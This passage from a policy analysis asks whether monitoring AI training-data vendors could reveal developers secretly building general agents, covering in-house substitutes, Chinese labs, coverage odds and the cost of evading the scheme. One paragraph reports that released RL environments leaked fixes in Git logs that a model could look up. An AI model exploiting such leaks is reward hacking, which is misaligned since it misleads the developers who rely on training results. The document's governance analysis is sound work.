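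Dagher's argument based on the leading vendors' accumulated know-how is weaker. The founder's remark about quality control, which Dagher cites as support, is about how hard the work is, not how few companies can do it. AfterQuery and micro1 also grew very quickly without years of such experience. Huxiu reports that many founders of Chinese data startups privately admit they have no technical advantage. Buyers can't always tell good data from bad either, and one developer may praise a batch that another finds useless.

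Developers' spending is better evidence than any of these arguments. In January 2026, Barber and Denain reported that developers were doing much more of the work in-house, yet Mercor earned more in the next six months than in all of 2025. In-house work seems to have added to purchases instead of replacing them, at least while demand was growing so fast. But in an article about the Australian vendor Appen, Palazzolo notes that data-labelling companies' customers have cut spending from time to time, and calls the companies important but "not absolutely crucial".

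### In-house teams

No developer publishes how much of its training material comes from vendors, its own staff or its own models, so estimates of how much staff and models substitute for vendors are mostly guesswork.

In-house teams are probably the most important substitute for vendors' expert work. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building one to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since it was founded. One motive is to save money. Mercor's gross margin is 33 percent, so a client that hired the same experts directly could save up to a third of the price, although some of that third pays for management the client would have to take over.

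Chinese developers have gone further and built their own recruiting platforms. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) to show a model how they would do a piece of work, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). A single task can take hours. These platforms do much of what Mercor does, but no outside company holds the records.

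A developer with popular products can also learn from its customers. The coding company Cursor makes training tasks from its users' work, and Tencent collects feedback from more than 50 of its own businesses. Huxiu reports that Anthropic sends engineers into client companies to map how people work there and install its systems. This gives Anthropic some of the knowledge of real jobs that it would otherwise buy from a vendor's experts, but only for the companies that let its engineers in.

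One obstacle to preparing data in-house is that staff may not be rewarded for it. An insider told Huxiu that ByteDance's video-generation team has excellent data because very well-paid people prepare it themselves. Nobody wanted to lead the same effort for language models, the insider said, because promotions went to people who published papers or designed new architectures. This is one anonymous person's view of one company, but it suggests that some developers buy data because of how they reward their staff. A company determined to hide a project could change those rewards.

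### Partners, models and open collections

Software companies know their own products better than any vendor that copies them. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and the biology-software company Benchling, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think the partners probably help to make environments or tasks, but don't know the terms. Google needs no partner for office work because it owns Sheets, Docs and Slides. Some software companies don't want agents using their products. Amazon has blocked most agents and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

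Models have already replaced much of the human work in making programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process called SWE-rebench, which starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from public projects on GitHub. It keeps those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program. The process then runs the tests before and after the change, and accepts the task only if at least one test fails before and passes after, and the change breaks nothing that already worked. About 21,300 tasks, or 5 percent, pass these checks. Another process, SWE-smith, makes new tasks by putting bugs into working programs.

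This method doesn't carry over easily to a merger memo, which has no test that fails before a lawyer's correction and passes after it. Some companies are trying to get models to write rubrics, but Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that developers still mainly used material made by people. Models probably do more of this work now. Dagher reports that Mercor now spends more on running AI models than on its employees. A frontier developer can use the same models at cost, and its own newest models before anyone else, so vendors add less as models do more of the work.

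Some purchases are already easy to replace. A researcher quoted by Huxiu says that most small Chinese vendors sell almost only model-generated data, and that recordings of browser and computer use cost them almost nothing to make. Several vendors also resell reasoning copied from leading foreign models. A developer that stopped buying this material could make it within weeks.

Open collections of environments are free, so using them leaves no invoice. The largest that Kourabi and Patel mention, Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, includes well-known benchmarks, questions from textbooks and AI research exercises, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. The quality of open collections is uneven, though. Xiaomi released some of the environments behind its MiMo-V2.6 model, and CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds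 of these had leaks in their Git logs, the histories of changes to a program, where a model can sometimes look up the correct fix instead of working it out. CMLKevin and Sun want to start a service auditing environments, so they have a reason to stress such flaws.

A developer that leaves its vendors also keeps what it has bought. OpenAI can reuse its hundreds of copied websites for every new model. Huxiu reports that a developer that buys 100,000 examples may rework them into 300,000. A company that expected a ban could stock up first, and the overseer would see at most one large order from before the ban. The stock would lose value as the models mastered the tasks, so stocking up would delay the company's need for vendors more than end it.

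The substitutes for vendors are strong for programming and weak for professional work that only an expert can judge. Monitoring vendors is therefore a fairly good way to detect general agents, since breadth across occupations is the hardest thing for developers to produce in-house. It is a poor way to detect a specialized coding agent or an agent that automates AI research, a field in which Barber and Denain say developers have enough expertise to make their own tasks.

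### China as a test case

Chinese developers come closest to a natural experiment in doing without vendors, because they developed without good ones nearby. Two accounts of how they got their data seem to conflict. Nathan Lambert, who visited many of them in spring 2026, found that they mostly built their own. Forbes reported in August that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies.

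Part of the conflict comes from the way others have quoted Lambert. Dagher quotes Lambert as finding "almost no data industry", but those words don't appear in Lambert's own, more careful account, Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Lambert had asked whether Chinese developers bought American environments or had similar suppliers at home. The answer was that China's data industry was of relatively poor quality and that building in-house was often better. The developers' own researchers spent a good deal of time making environments.

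Lambert also met only some of the buyers. The notes include visits to Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai, but none to ByteDance, Tencent or DeepSeek. The $500 million estimate came from executives at ByteDance and Tencent. A data vendor's account in Huxiu fits this division fairly well: ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have increased their outside purchases this year, DeepSeek has created jobs for data buyers, MiniMax is only starting to organize its purchasing, and Moonshot seldom buys.

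Buying habits also changed during the year, and a visitor in the spring would have missed much of the change. Huxiu reports that ByteDance turned from internal data to large outside purchases. Its own programmers had avoided its early coding model, so it collected little useful feedback from them. In July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not train on the outputs of competitors' models, a shortcut known as *distillation*. ByteDance set aside more than $10 million for outside programming data and worked with Turing as well as Chinese vendors. For other fields, it bought from expert platforms abroad that charge $50 to $250 an hour.

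So both accounts can be broadly right. Because Chinese vendors do poor work, a developer can reasonably make its own tasks or buy them from American vendors, and most large developers seem to do both.

Moonshot's reliance on vendors is less clear. Kourabi and Patel believe that it bought environments from Surge, while Huxiu's source says it seldom buys from anyone. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot made one large purchase, but neither is supported by documents.

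The reported amounts are also hard to reconcile. Huxiu estimates the total Chinese budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan a year, or roughly $150–300 million. It says ByteDance, which it calls the country's biggest buyer from outside vendors, spends tens of millions of dollars a year across dozens of them worldwide. At that rate, six developers would be unlikely to spend $500 million with American companies alone. The $500 million estimate may include simple labelling, which Huxiu's budget figure leaves out, or it may be too high. The reports are more trustworthy on the growth in buying than on any of the totals.

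China also shows the drawbacks of doing without good vendors. For two years many Chinese developers relied on distillation, which Huxiu says brought them to 80 or 90 percent of the leading models' performance cheaply and quickly, but could never take them past the models they copied. An insider told Huxiu that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data. ByteDance stopped relying on distillation and began buying from vendors. Its choice supports premise 5, though not all Chinese buying reflects need. A purchasing manager told Huxiu that developers sometimes buy because they have the budget and chips are scarce, or because using an outside vendor distances them from data of doubtful legality. Developers that buy for these reasons could stop fairly easily.

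### What 75 percent coverage would catch

Suppose three-quarters of all orders go to vendors that report, and a developer places three orders, choosing a vendor for each independently. Each order has a one in four chance of going unreported. The chance that all three go unreported is 0.25³, or 1.6 percent, so the overseer has about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one.

That is less useful than it sounds, because one order rarely shows what a developer is building. If the overseer needs to see all three orders to recognize a general agent, its chance of doing so is 0.75³, or 42 percent. Developers also tend to place their orders with the same supplier, because they build up relationships with vendors.

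| How the developer places its three orders | At least one recorded | All three recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a supplier independently each time | 98% | 42% |
| Gives all three to one supplier, ignoring whether it reports | 75% | 75% |
| Chooses only suppliers that don't report | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the 75 percent reflects only other developers' orders. Raising market coverage to 95 percent would make no difference for this developer as long as one capable supplier stayed outside the scheme. A high four-firm share has the same limitation.

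An empty record is therefore hard to interpret. If no violators avoided the reporting vendors, only 1.6 percent of violators would have no recorded orders. If half avoided them, about 51 percent would have none (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.016), and an empty record could not reassure the overseer.

### What avoidance would cost

The expense of a modest hidden project would not deter a frontier developer. If a developer wanted 300 tasks in each of 40 occupations, and each task took 20 hours of expert work, including checking, the 12,000 tasks would take 240,000 hours. At the $50 to $250 an hour that ByteDance's foreign suppliers charge, the work would cost $12–60 million. About 240 people, six for each occupation, could finish it in six months. The high figure is about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026.

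But 12,000 tasks may be far too few. Model trainers told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples make a model fairly capable in one field. Even at the lower number, 40 fields would need 400,000 examples, which would take eight months to buy at the 50,000 tasks a month that Foody mentions. If each task took 20 hours, an in-house operation at that pace would need more than 6,000 full-time experts. Handshake, which specializes in this work, employs about 800 people full-time. Models could write many of the tasks and reduce the number of people needed, which makes this the most uncertain part of the estimate.

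Hiring on that scale would be difficult to hide, because the developer would have to advertise for accountants, nurses and lawyers. The vendors would have no records of the work, but hundreds or thousands of workers could report it, and unlike most vendors' contractors, they would probably know whom they worked for.

Monitoring would also push compliant developers to make more of their tasks in-house. Confidentiality is already one of their reasons for doing so, and government records of their orders would strengthen it. Each compliant developer that stopped using vendors would reduce the overseer's coverage and make a violator's departure less suspicious. For example, OpenAI's growing in-house team would produce the same fall in orders as a secret project. An overseer could ask developers to report the tasks they make themselves, but it would then have to trust the companies it was checking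 or inspect them directly.

The method would work best on developers that can't replace their vendors. A young company with no popular product, few staff and a need for expert tasks in many professions would probably have to buy those tasks, and could lose months if it tried to recruit all the experts itself. The records could also reveal a large developer's plans if they changed gradually and no one there had yet decided to hide them. A large developer might even be easier to monitor because its research teams often make their own deals with vendors. If the company decided to avoid vendors that report to the overseer, every team would have to comply, and a few stray orders could reveal the project.

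A large developer that planned ahead would most likely escape this monitoring. Google has its own office programs and billions of users, and OpenAI is already building the team it would need. For companies like these, premise 5 is true only in the sense that leaving the vendors would be slow and inconvenient. Premise 6 fails for a developer prepared to break a ban on general agents, because its reasons to leave would far outweigh the inconvenience.

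Chinese developers could partly do without American vendors. Those vendors' records would reveal a good deal about ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as long as those companies kept buying from them. But CMLKevin and Sun report that domestic vendors already supply environments to the leading Chinese developers, although the two writers consider these vendors unreliable. The gap in quality may not last. UniPat, one of the newer domestic vendors, has published a test with 106 tasks in 23 business programs and another with 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law. American reporting rules would give Chinese buyers another reason to help domestic vendors improve.
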